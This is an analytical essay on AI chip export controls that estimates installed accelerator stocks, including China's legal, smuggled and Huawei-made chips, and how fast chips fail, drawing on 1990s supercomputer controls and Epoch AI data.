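# How long AI chips already delivered limit the leverage of chip suppliers

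## Why does control over chip sales miss the chips already delivered?

Accelerators, or AI chips, are processors designed for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Examples include Nvidia's A100 and H100 and Google's TPU. Training a leading model takes thousands of them, wired together in a large data centre. Because the chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100.

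Few firms can make AI chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of those on sale. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the designs of Nvidia, Google and others, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists this concentration as one of four properties that make computing power easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. The other three are that large clusters of chips are easy to detect, their computing power is easy to measure, and sellers can keep chips from a buyer because, unlike data, algorithms and trained models, chips are physical objects that can't easily be copied. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the supply chain with that of nuclear technology.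 Each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three.

However, exclusion works only at the moment of sale. After delivery, the buyer benefits from the chip being a physical object, because a government on another continent has no way to remove it from the buyer's data centre, even though it can still refuse to send more.

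### What a coalition can offer and withhold

Many users of accelerators rent computing power over the internet from data-centre operators. Customer screening, often called know-your-customer rules, requires these operators to identify their customers and report certain uses, so that people with dangerous plans cannot easily hire the machines. In the version Belfield sketches, companies report large data centres, very large training runs and large computing jobs for foreign clients, and auditors later receive detailed but anonymised usage reports. In one technique he describes, auditors send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The challenges show whether a chip is in use without revealing what it is working on.

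Screening in one country does little if the customer can rent accelerators in another. Suppose a group of states, the coalition, adopts common screening rules and also controls chip exports. A holdout is a jurisdiction that hosts accelerators but has not adopted the rules. The coalition can promise new chips to holdouts that join, and it can set a cut-off date from which coalition suppliers send no more chips to those that refuse. Supply leverage is the influence that the coalition has because it can grant or withhold new chips.

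Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement is a proposal of this kind, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international AI agency would certify each country's rules for the most advanced AI systems (a wider condition than customer screening alone), and countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips. Access to chips is the main reward for taking part. The agreement would start with a registry that gives every chip a unique identifier, then add custody records, random audits and eventually hardware features. Belfield acknowledges that the proposal assumes AI progress will keep depending on ever more computing power. He thinks the case for it would be much weaker if algorithms improved sharply or developers learned to spread training over many sites.

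A coalition might use supply leverage for denial or inducement, and chips already delivered affect the two differently. Denial aims to keep a holdout's computing power low, whatever its government decides, so every working chip in the holdout's data centres directly weakens the policy. Inducement aims to make refusal so damaging that the holdout adopts the rules, ideally without the coalition having to carry out its threat. Old chips weaken inducement only indirectly, by letting the government put off its decision. A holdout that wants to keep up with the leading countries might find a cut-off intolerable within a year. One that is content to rent out its existing machines could delay for much longer, and those machines would be open to unscreened customers throughout.

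### Stock and flow

The installed stock is all the accelerators already delivered to a place and still usable. New shipments add to this stock, so a cut-off stops the additions but doesn't remove the chips already there.

A hypothetical holdout has 100,000 chips, buys 40,000 more each year, and loses 5% of its stock each year to irreparable faults. Its stock next year is 95% of this year's stock plus any chips delivered in between.

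| Years after the cut-off date | Stock if shipments continue | Stock if shipments stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 135,000 | 95,000 |
| 2 | 168,000 | 90,000 |
| 3 | 200,000 | 86,000 |

After three years, the cut-off has left the holdout with 114,000 fewer chips, a loss of more than half of what it would otherwise have had. That is a severe penalty for refusing, but it does little to deny the holdout computing power, since 86,000 chips are still running and the coalition has no say over who rents them. If the holdout sees the cut-off coming and receives one more year of deliveries first, it starts from 135,000 chips.

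Nearly all the figures in the stopped column depend on the 5% annual loss rate. At that rate, the stock of chips would take thirteen and a half years to halve, compared with about three years at 20%.

Chips leave useful service in three ways, and only the third gives suppliers much influence after delivery. First, chips break down. The relevant measure is the permanent loss rate, the share of chips that drop out for good in a year, which is lower than the failure rate because technicians can repair some faults. Second, chips become obsolete when newer ones do so much more with the same electricity and floor space that the owner would rather replace a working chip. This assumes the owner can buy newer chips, which a cut-off prevents. Third, a working chip may come to depend on things its owner cannot supply, such as spare parts, skilled repair, and updates to software and firmware (the low-level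 code that starts a device and controls its hardware).

### The supercomputer controls of the 1990s

American officials faced a version of this problem thirty years ago, with supercomputers. The United States had restricted computer exports to communist countries since the early Cold War, and in 1984 it agreed with Japan, the only serious rival producer, to control the most powerful machines jointly. In 1991 the two governments set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second (Mtops), and at the end of 1993 they renegotiated it to 1,500 Mtops. William Reinsch, then the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, testified in 1998 that the average desktop PC was by then faster than the supercomputers of the 195-Mtops rule (*Testimony of William A. Reinsch*, 1998).

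In 1995 the government commissioned a study from Stanford University on where the line should lie. In *Building on the Basics*, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) argued that controls made sense only if three premises held: some problems of great importance to national security needed high-performance computers, some countries of concern had the skill to work on them, and the machines had features that made control possible. They used the term "controllability" for how far governments and vendors could monitor and regulate the sale, transfer and use of computers at a tolerable cost. They treated it as a matter of degree, and partly of judgement, because people disagree about what cost is tolerable.

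Controllability in this sense includes use, so it did not end when a machine was shipped. Goodman and colleagues listed the qualities that let authorities keep track of a machine and enforce its proper use, and most of them concern machines already delivered. Large machines that need liquid cooling and special power supplies are hard to move unnoticed. A vendor can keep track of a dozen units but not tens of thousands, and the companies they asked said tracking becomes difficult somewhere between about 200 units and several thousand. Tracking is also harder when sales through dealers break the chain of records, low entry prices widen the market, and old machines are resold.

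One maker of high-end systems told the Stanford team that customers removed half of its machines within four years of installation and took nearly all out of service within eight to ten. These figures do not show how long the computers could have stayed in use, because owners were free to buy replacements and removed machines were not necessarily scrapped. Where product cycles ran to one or two years, a large second-hand market appeared two to three years after a model's launch, and the vendor might no longer know where a machine was. The team therefore assumed that the systems which set its lower limit for control could no longer be controlled about two years after first shipment.

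Goodman and colleagues noted that a computer that has solved a problem of a given size can always solve it again, and that the computing power a given task requires tends to fall as algorithms improve. An old machine therefore tends to get better at a fixed task even as it falls behind newer machines. Obsolescence should give little comfort to a government worried about one particular dangerous use.

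After delivery, suppliers got their best information from maintaining the machines. Makers of large systems relied on the trained staff who serviced installations as their "eyes and ears" in the field. But the fastest-growing class of machine, in which several ordinary processors share one memory, could run for years with little or no vendor support.

The same machines were easy to enlarge. An owner switched the computer off and added processor boards, and one Cray model could even stay on. In March 1994 a Silicon Graphics system with two processors cost $128,000, and the full version with eighteen cost $1.2 million. A buyer could legally import the small system and expand it later, and the vendor might never find out. This worry applies only partly to accelerators, because the boards that enlarged a workstation held commodity processors sold everywhere, while a holdout that wants to enlarge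 an AI cluster needs more of the chips the coalition withholds.

Before upgrades became easy, they looked like a way to induce cooperation. Shortly after the Soviet Union broke up, *High-Performance Computing*, a paper by Goodman, Levin and other American and Russian specialists, proposed installing Western computers in Russia under tight restrictions and relaxing these step by step as trust grew. The prospect of receiving processors, memory and better software later would give each site a reason to cooperate. Tracking the machines was feasible at the time, since Cray had an installed base of roughly 400 and Intel had shipped 300 to 400 parallel systems. Such a scheme fails once the owner of a delivered machine can get upgrades elsewhere.

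Restrictions on the use of exported supercomputers had a mixed record. In 1986 the Indian weather bureau received a Cray under safeguards that barred the country's scientists from using it. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart report that frustration with such constraints, and with the price of foreign supercomputers, pushed Indian institutes to build their own from commercially available processors. The first to draw wide attention, the Param 8600, appeared in 1992. Russia and China were also building supercomputers around Western chips, though all three countries lagged behind the West.

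### The thresholds that followed

From this, the Stanford team derived a floor below which control was futile. The floor was 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops in mid-1995, rising to about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and past 16,000 before the end of the decade. Military uses that required more than the floor clustered starting at about 7,000 Mtops and again at about 10,000. According to Georgia Tech's catalogue entry for *Building on the Basics*, the study provided much of the basis for the policy President Clinton announced in October 1995.

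The new rules took effect in January 1996 and sorted countries into four tiers, according to *Export Controls* (1998), a review by the GAO, Congress's auditors. Sales to Western Europe and Japan needed no licence. Sales to the second tier, which covered much of Asia, Africa, Latin America and Central and Eastern Europe, needed one only above 10,000 Mtops. In the third tier, which included Russia and China, civilian buyers needed a licence above 7,000 Mtops and military or weapons-related buyers needed one from 2,000. Sales to the fourth tier, countries the United States classed as terrorist, were almost completely banned.

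GAO's auditors criticized the Stanford team for offering no empirical support for calling machines uncontrollable and for never calculating the costs they described as intolerable. Officials could not explain why the threshold was 2,000 Mtops, well below the level the study had declared uncontrollable. GAO also asked government agencies whether any country of concern had upgraded an American computer in breach of the restrictions, and the agencies had no evidence of it. This is weak reassurance, because inspectors who visited exported machines could confirm that a computer was present but not what it was doing, and China refused such visits altogether until June 1998.

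Goodman and Wolcott returned to the subject with Patrick Homer in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), which according to Georgia Tech provided much of the basis for another major revision of the controls in 1999. They found controls on hardware "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". Computing had many important military uses, but they struggled to find uses that a worrying country would actually pursue and that only controllable machines made possible. They thought licensing officers could address upgrades by judging each computer by the highest performance it could reach, instead of its configuration on the day of export.

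Reinsch concluded that Cold War controls had helped to keep big machines that needed extensive support away from the Soviet bloc, but had failed with computers that sold cheaply in the thousands and needed little support. Accelerators resemble both kinds. They sell in far greater numbers than any workstation of the 1990s, but the ones that matter most sit in large data centres that need a lot of power and cooling, and their owners may still need something from the supplier.

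## How many chips are already in place, and whose are they?

Nobody publishes a full count of the world's AI chips. The most detailed estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and start from chip designers' sales. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that sales up to the end of 2025 came to about 20 million H100e. Fewer were running, because delivered chips can wait months for installation. About 16 million H100e were in operation at that date if the wait is one quarter, and about 12 million if it is two.

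The total has risen steeply since then. Broadcom, which supplies Google with its TPUs, shipped about 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is probably more than all the AI computing power in China at the end of 2025.

### From revenue to chip counts

Nvidia rarely discloses how many chips it has sold, so Epoch AI estimates the number from revenue. As Epoch's *Methodology* explains, Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing every quarter. Epoch divides that revenue among chip models, relying mostly on what Nvidia tells investors, and then divides each model's share by its estimated average price to get the number of chips. To convert that number to H100e, Epoch multiplies it by the model's peak speed relative to an H100, measured in 8-bit operations, a low-precision arithmetic that AI developers now use widely.

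Nvidia made the H20, a slowed-down chip, for the Chinese market. Sales of roughly $12 billion in 2024, at about $12,000 per chip, imply nearly a million chips. An H20 has only 15% of the H100's peak speed, so Epoch AI counts them as about 144,000 H100 equivalents (H100e).

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million. That is close enough for a world total, but the Blackwell shortfall is larger in computing power than in number of chips, since each Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100e.

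The evidence for other makers is weaker. Epoch AI estimates the number of Google's chips from Broadcom's revenue and likely production costs, Amazon's partly from the size of known data centres, and Huawei's from outside analysts' figures. Most of the 90% ranges in its *AI Chip Sales* extend about a factor of 1.5 above and below the central estimate.

Epoch does not subtract chips that owners have scrapped or switched off. It argues that retirements hardly affect the world total because sales have grown so fast, and its quarterly figures support this. Chips sold in 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100e, so losing all of them would reduce the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 by only 8%. Retirements would matter more to a holdout after a cut-off, because it would have no new deliveries to replace the chips it lost.

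H100e also measures only rated arithmetic speed, while a chip's usefulness depends on other things such as memory and the links between chips. Epoch estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity measured in 8-bit operations had grown 2.6 times. So at least for running agents, newer chips can be further ahead of old ones than their H100e ratings suggest.

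### How fast the total is growing

Epoch AI says the world's computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. It fitted this trend to the H100e sold in each quarter, so the figure measures growth in quarterly additions rather than in the installed stock. Quarterly additions grew about sixfold in 2023, when the H100 set off a rush of buying, and Epoch AI estimates that they have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

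Ignoring retirements, the stock of chips is the sum of past sales, so if sales grew at a constant rate for long enough, the stock would grow at the same rate. When sales growth slows, the stock keeps growing faster than sales for a while. In 2025 the stock tripled to 20 million H100e, although additions were only 2.7 times those of 2024. About 13 million of the 20 million arrived during the year. If additions in 2026 are 2.5 times those of 2025, another 33 million will arrive and the stock will end the year at about 53 million, 2.7 times its starting level. After one more year at that pace, the two growth rates would be almost equal.

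The figure of 3.3 describes the stock's growth over the whole period since 2022 fairly well, but it is too high for late 2026, when something near 2.6 fits better. Epoch sees some signs of a further slowdown in additions, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Even at the lower rate, a holdout's share of the world total would shrink rapidly once its deliveries stopped.

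### What China holds

China is the best-documented case of a country building up a stock of AI chips under export controls, which makes it a useful example whatever part it might play in a future coalition. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the computing power sold by the end of 2025, and that this share has fallen over time. The figure excludes smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

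Most of the amounts in the table are sums of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates. Their ranges come from adding up the quarterly low ends and, separately, the high ends, which probably makes them a little too wide. The smuggling figure comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) and has its own 90% range.

| Origin of China's chips | H100e by end of 2025 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100s bought in 2022 before the controls | about 35,000 | rough guess |
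| A800 and H800, sold until October 2023 | 155,000 | 120,000–190,000 |
| H20, sold from February 2024 | 224,000 | 180,000–280,000 |
| Smuggled | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| Made by Huawei | 708,000 | 570,000–900,000 |

These add up to about 1.8 million H100e, or 9% of the world total, though uncertainty about smuggling alone means the sum could be anywhere from 1.4 million to 2.7 million. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and reaches a similar result, with about 10% of AI computing power since 2022 ending up in China, including what China makes itself. The true figure could well be higher. The Federal Reserve (2026), charting Epoch's data on AI computing systems, treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems.

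#### Chips that Nvidia sold legally

The United States first restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips as a class in October 2022. Nvidia had sold about 590,000 A100s worldwide in the first nine months of that year. The guess in the table assumes that Chinese buyers took about a fifth of them, which was their share of Nvidia's data-centre sales a year later. It leaves out A100s sold in 2020 and 2021, but even with those included, these chips are now a small part of China's total.

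Nvidia responded to the controls with versions of its chips that fell within the new limits. The A800 and H800 stayed legal until October 2023, and by Epoch's measure an H800 is as fast as an H100. After the United States tightened the rules, Nvidia released the much slower H20 and sold about 1.5 million of them before and around April 2025, when the United States began to require a licence for that chip too. The United States lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted imports. According to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended in July, but sold about $650 million worth elsewhere. The H20 total in the table probably includes the chips sold outside China, so it may be too high by several thousand H100e.

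A January 2026 rule made it possible to sell China the H200, which is far more powerful than the H20. To get a licence, exporters must show that these sales will not reduce the chip-making capacity available to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. Nvidia was preparing to ship in April 2026. Epoch counts each H200 as one H100, so a million of them would add almost as much computing power as China had bought legally or made at home by the end of 2025. The number of licences Washington grants could therefore matter more than the entire H20 trade.

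#### Smuggled chips

Epoch combined two calculations to reach its estimate of 660,000 H100e. First it added up the chips that indictments and journalists allege were diverted or missing, and scaled up the total to allow for undetected cases. This gave about 530,000. Then it estimated how many chips sellers inside China were handling, which gave about 700,000. The combined estimate is close to the computing power that the AI company xAI had at the time.

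The alleged cases alone amount to almost 300,000 H100e. Courts have not ruled on many of them, and some of the chips may never have reached China. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered, and Epoch considered shares from 10% to 80%.

Other analysts have made similar estimates. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria of the publication ChinaTalk estimated the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100e. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zakaria started from the think tank's figure and Epoch based part of its model on the same work.

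About half of the smuggled chips in Epoch's estimate for 2025 are Blackwells. Smuggled chips may therefore be the most modern part of China's stock, although their owners can hardly ask Nvidia openly for repairs.

#### Chips made in China

Huawei's Ascend chips are the largest item in the table, and in 2025 they overtook Nvidia's as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper. Huawei's output rose from about 180,000 H100e in 2024 to about 530,000 in 2025. These figures are rough (Epoch warns against taking its ranges for Huawei too literally), and they omit smaller Chinese makers such as Cambricon. A supply cut-off does not end Huawei's production, so a model in which the holdout's stock only shrinks does not fit China.

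Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Each AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, fast memory packed close to the processor, and Chinese factories make little of it. Epoch estimates that by 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and will get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, giving it about 100 times as much computing power in total. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would rise to only about 11% of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* compares single chips. It finds that the best American ones are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and projects that the gap will widen to seventeen times by 2027.

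Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is an example of this output in use. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first AI building was running by June 2025. Epoch AI follows the site in satellite images, where blurred colours over the cooling towers show that the fans are turning. It estimates the number of chips from the buildings' capacity, the type of chip available and a report that about 76% of the racks in the area are occupied. By August 2026 three buildings were in operation, with about 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts of power for the computers, at a cost of $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. A fourth building should bring the site to 104,000 H100e at the end of 2026, and a fifth to 141,000 in early 2028.

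In a November 2026 study summarised in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Ben Cottier put Horinger's capacity at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. This implies that Colossus 2 has nearly 1.2 million H100e, about the same computing power as all the chips China had legally bought or made by the end of 2025.

### The Gulf, India and South-East Asia

For countries other than China and the United States, the customs figures mainly give an upper limit on how much computing power they hold. Epoch attributes 72% of the computing power since 2022 to the United States and about 10% to China, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. If the world total is 20 million H100e, that would be about 3.6 million. This includes Europe, Japan and everyone else, so the Gulf states, India and South-East Asia together held less, possibly much less.

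Malaysia shows how hard it is to be more exact. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with data centres in Malaysia, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to press reports that Epoch cites. Nvidia found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The allegation that the missing chips went to China is unproven, so Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none did. Trade statistics for 2024 and 2025 have a similar gap. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If chips have moved from Malaysia to China, a count of Malaysia's imports overstates how many remain there.

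Even so, the 86,000 chips bring a single cloud company in South-East Asia close to the 100,000 held by the hypothetical holdout in the previous section.

### Whose law reaches the chips

A chip in a holdout may have a foreign owner. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. All but Meta rent out computing power through large cloud businesses, and such companies can build data centres abroad.

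This gives a coalition a second way to reach the installed stock. Suppose American cloud companies own 60,000 of the hypothetical holdout's 100,000 chips. The United States could require those companies to identify their customers wherever they operate, and punish them at home if they did not. The holdout's refusal would then leave 40,000 chips open to unscreened customers, and the coalition would have ensured that customers of the other 60,000 were screened without withholding anything.

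The host government could resist by forbidding data centres on its soil to pass customer records to foreign authorities, or by requiring foreign companies to work through a local partner with a controlling stake. In an open dispute, it could seize the buildings. But each of these steps would put off other foreign investors, and a government that is merely slow to adopt screening rules has little reason to take them. I expect home-country law to work well when the host government is indifferent, but badly when it is hostile.

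A coalition needs to know how many chips in a holdout country are beyond the reach of coalition law. Epoch's owner and customs estimates count chips by owner and by location separately, so they do not give this number directly. Estimating it would require going through the country's data centres one by one.

American export controls generally allow Chinese companies to rent chips in other countries, with restrictions on certain uses and customers. Neither Epoch's ownership figures nor its smuggling estimate includes these rentals, so a country's own stock understates what its companies can use. However, a coalition could screen companies renting chips wherever its members or their companies run the data centres.

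### Buying ahead of controls

Buyers who expect a cut-off have a reason to order early, and sales of the Chinese versions of Nvidia's chips peaked shortly before each ban. Combined sales of the A800 and H800 rose from 17,000 H100e in the first quarter of 2023 to 66,000 in the third, then fell to 23,000 in the quarter when the ban arrived. H20 sales peaked in the first quarter of 2025, just before the licence requirement.

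I don't think the growth in sales of Nvidia's A800 and H800, the Chinese versions of its A100 and H100, is strong evidence of stockpiling. Sales of the A100 and H100 to the rest of the world grew about as fast, nearly quadrupling over the same three quarters of 2023. Epoch's estimates also assume that the A800 and H800 made up about 20% of Nvidia's revenue through most of that year, so they might not show a burst of early orders even if there was one. The H20 is a better test because Nvidia disclosed its sales for the spring of 2025. They came to $4.6 billion, or about 13% of Nvidia's computing revenue, which is close to China's share in 2024. Stockpiling should have raised that share, unless Nvidia had no more chips to sell.

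The parts for Huawei's chips give a stronger hint of stockpiling. A commenter in the forum discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* claims that the processors and memory inside the Ascend 910C all came from imported stock, enough for 1.1 million chips. Epoch estimates that Huawei had made about 650,000 of these chips by the end of 2025. This is only a forum comment, but if it is right, much of the output counted as domestic was made from foreign parts that Huawei already had, and production could continue for a time after imports stopped.

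Early buying also requires suppliers to have spare chips. Computing power was scarce in the first half of 2026, and the price of renting chips had risen by about 30%, so suppliers could not have filled a sudden large order without making other customers wait. Buyers would have more time to place their orders if a coalition negotiated in public for a year or two.

China has obtained more Nvidia chips through gaps in the export controls than by stockpiling before they began. After the first controls took effect, Chinese buyers legally acquired Nvidia chips equivalent to about 380,000 H100s, perhaps ten times what they had bought in the nine months before the controls. They did not need to stockpile because, for most of the next two and a half years, Nvidia had another chip it could still legally sell them.

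## How fast do the chips break?

The hypothetical holdout with 100,000 chips loses 5% of them each year. That rate is hard to verify because the companies that run the largest fleets rarely publish how many chips they discard. They publish how often machines log errors or how often faults stop a job, and both happen far more often than a chip fails permanently.

### From an error to a dead chip

Nvidia's AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, and a server usually holds four or eight of them. Heat, wear or cosmic rays can flip bits in a GPU's memory. The GPU corrects a single flipped bit automatically. It can't correct two bits that flip together, so it logs an error and replaces the bad row of memory with a spare. If no spare is left, an A100 or H100 can still stop the affected program, close off the faulty memory and continue with other work.

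When that fails too, someone has to reset the chip or restart the server, which interrupts the running job. If restarting doesn't help, the machine needs a technician, who may only have to reseat a loose board. A chip counts towards the permanent loss rate only if nobody gets it working again.

Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, counted 63,253 errors on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, between January 2022 and May 2024. The errors came from 848 GPUs, about half of them A100s, for an average of 75 errors per GPU. A server ran for an average of 67 hours between errors, but most errors did not disable it permanently. A typical recovery took about 20 minutes, and servers were available 99.5% of the time.

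A few bad chips can also distort the count. On Delta, the most common type of error made up 61% of the total, and one GPU produced 99% of those errors. Most of the double-bit memory errors occurred on six chips while the machine was in testing, and Cui and colleagues think the operators probably replaced those chips. On the H100s that Delta added later, the researchers logged ten double-bit errors and five failures to find a spare row. That was more than they expected, but those chips had seen little use and it was too early to call it a trend.

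Counting interruptions gets closer to the number of broken chips but still overstates it. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024) tracked two Meta clusters, one with 16,000 A100s and one with 8,000, for eleven months. Failures interrupted jobs 6.5 times per thousand server-days in the larger cluster and 2.34 times in the smaller one. If each of these failures had permanently broken a server, servers would have lasted an average of five months in the larger cluster and fourteen in the smaller one, even though both used A100s.

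The rate in the larger cluster also swung between about 2.5 and 17.5 failures per thousand server-days within a year. A driver bug was the main cause of failures in late 2023, and bad network links on a handful of servers caused a spike in the summer of 2024. Some increases came from new health checks that detected faults nobody had looked for before. Kokolis and colleagues distinguish transient faults from permanent ones, which need repair or replacement by a vendor. They say technicians swapped GPUs about three times as often in the larger cluster, but they don't give the number of swaps, which would be much closer to a permanent loss rate than the failure rate is.

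### Faults in Meta's training runs

The most widely cited figures come from the training of Llama 3, Meta's large language model, on 16,384 H100s. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), 419 unexpected interruptions occurred in 54 days. Meta's engineers put 148 of them down to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory. A yearly failure rate follows in three steps:

1. 148 + 72 = 220 chip faults.
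2. 220 ÷ 16,384 = 1.34% of the chips in 54 days.
3. 1.34% × (365 ÷ 54) = 9.1% a year.

Adding the smaller GPU categories, such as faults in the chip's on-board control processor, brings the count to 268 and the rate to 11.1%. Meta's table gives the 148 faults as 30.1% of all interruptions, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%. The counts are probably right, because they add up to 419 and the percentages don't add up to 100.

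The permanent loss rate was probably well below 9%, because one bad chip can interrupt a run several times before engineers find it, and some of the 220 chips must have worked again after a reset or repair. The fact that Meta's engineers had to do significant manual work only three times in the 54 days is weak evidence of how many chips recovered, since the automated system just needed to restart the job on healthy machines.

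Newer data from Meta point to a lower rate. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per thousand servers per day on a recurring training job with about 32,000 GPUs. The Llama 3 run had about 3.8, assuming eight chips per server, and a different mix of causes.

| Cause of interruption | Llama 3 run (419 in total) | Later job (678 in total) |
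|---|---|---|
| GPU processor | 148 (35%) | 50 (7%) |
| High-bandwidth memory | 72 (17%) | 155 (23%) |
| Devices on the server's internal bus (PCIe) | not listed | 122 (18%) |
| Network switches and cables | 35 (8%) | 36 (5%) |
| Solid-state drives | 3 (1%) | 30 (4%) |
| Silent data corruption | 6 (1%) | 37 (5%), with other numerical errors |
| Power supplies | 3 (1%) | not listed |
| Cooling | not listed | 2 (under 1%) |

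Processor and memory faults made up 30% of the later job's interruptions, equivalent to about 3.2% of the chips a year, again counting eight chips per server. Some of the PCIe faults were also in the GPUs. Counting all the PCIe faults and the remaining chip categories would raise the figure to 5.8%. Salpekar and colleagues credit the improvement partly to "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs". The low rate therefore slightly understates how often chips break, because chips that operators have already removed can't interrupt the job.

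Silent data corruption occurs when a chip returns wrong answers without reporting an error. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Google estimated that this happened every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. In the later Meta job, engineers traced all 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, and some investigations took days. A chip with this fault is hard to classify as working or broken, because it still runs and its owner may not know about the errors.

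### The half-life formula

If a stock loses a fraction *r* of its chips every year, the share left after *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*. Setting that equal to one half and taking logarithms gives the half-life:

*t* = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *r*)

| Permanent loss per year | Half-life | Left after 3 years | Left after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 97% | 95% |
| 3% | 23 years | 91% | 86% |
| 5% | 13.5 years | 86% | 77% |
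| 9% | 7.4 years | 75% | 62% |

Even if every faulty chip in the Llama 3 run had been beyond repair, a holdout with the same fault rate would still have three-quarters of its chips working after three years. The half-lives at the top of the table are not forecasts, because the formula assumes that an old chip is no more likely to fail than a new one. For most hardware, that stops being true at some point.

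### Early failures and wear-out

Hardware tends to fail often when it is new, then at a low and fairly steady rate for some years, then more and more often as parts wear out. Engineers call this the bathtub curve. Early failures come from manufacturing defects that factory tests missed, like those that caused most of Delta's worst memory errors. Many of these failures happen during a data centre's own testing or the first months of service, so most of a holdout's chips would be in the steady period on the day of a cut-off.

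Wear-out is harder to predict because few large fleets of GPUs have been both old and well documented. The best record comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues studied its 18,688 Nvidia GPUs over nearly seven years, from 2012 to 2019, in *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*. The machine went through three rounds of rework in that time.

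*A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed the records and counted 19,319 GPUs installed before 2016, only about 630 more than the machine could hold. So the operators seem to have needed to replace only roughly 1% of the chips a year in the first three years.

Of those 19,319 GPUs, 4,220 (22%) eventually suffered an uncorrectable memory error or lost contact with their server, many of them at around three and a half years old. Both faults were typical signs of a failing resistor on the circuit board. According to the conference abstract of *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*, Oak Ridge replaced half of the machine's GPUs between 2015 and 2017. That is about 9,300 GPUs, so more than half of those it removed had shown neither fault. Few of the replacements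 failed before Titan closed.

Titan's record could support either a long or a short estimate of chip life. An observer in 2015 would have measured a loss of about 1% a year, which implies a half-life of 69 years. But a fleet that loses 1% a year for three years and 15% a year after that would lose half its chips in seven years. Titan's trouble came from one weak component, though, and another model of chip may not have such a weakness or may develop it later.

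Cooling also made a large difference. Cold air entered Titan's cabinets from below. According to Goedecke's blog post *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, the published survival curves show that over 95% of the GPUs in the lowest third of each cabinet survived three years. Within that third, six-year survival was above 90% in the coolest positions and above 60% in the warmest. Repeated heating and cooling also strains the connections between a chip and its board, so a GPU that runs hot but steadily may outlast one that its owner often switches on and off.

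Nobody yet knows how soon H100s will wear out, since the oldest have been in service for only about four years. They draw far more power than Titan's chips did. A holdout whose chips developed something like the resistor fault would also be worse off than Oak Ridge, which could order thousands of new GPUs.

### The claim of one to three years

In October 2024, Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* quoted an unnamed senior specialist at Alphabet, who reportedly said that GPUs doing AI work 60% to 70% of the time typically survive one to two years, and three at most. TrendForce's *Datacenter GPUs May Have an Astonishingly Short Lifespan* (2024) repeated the claim within days, and BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* repeated it again in August 2026.

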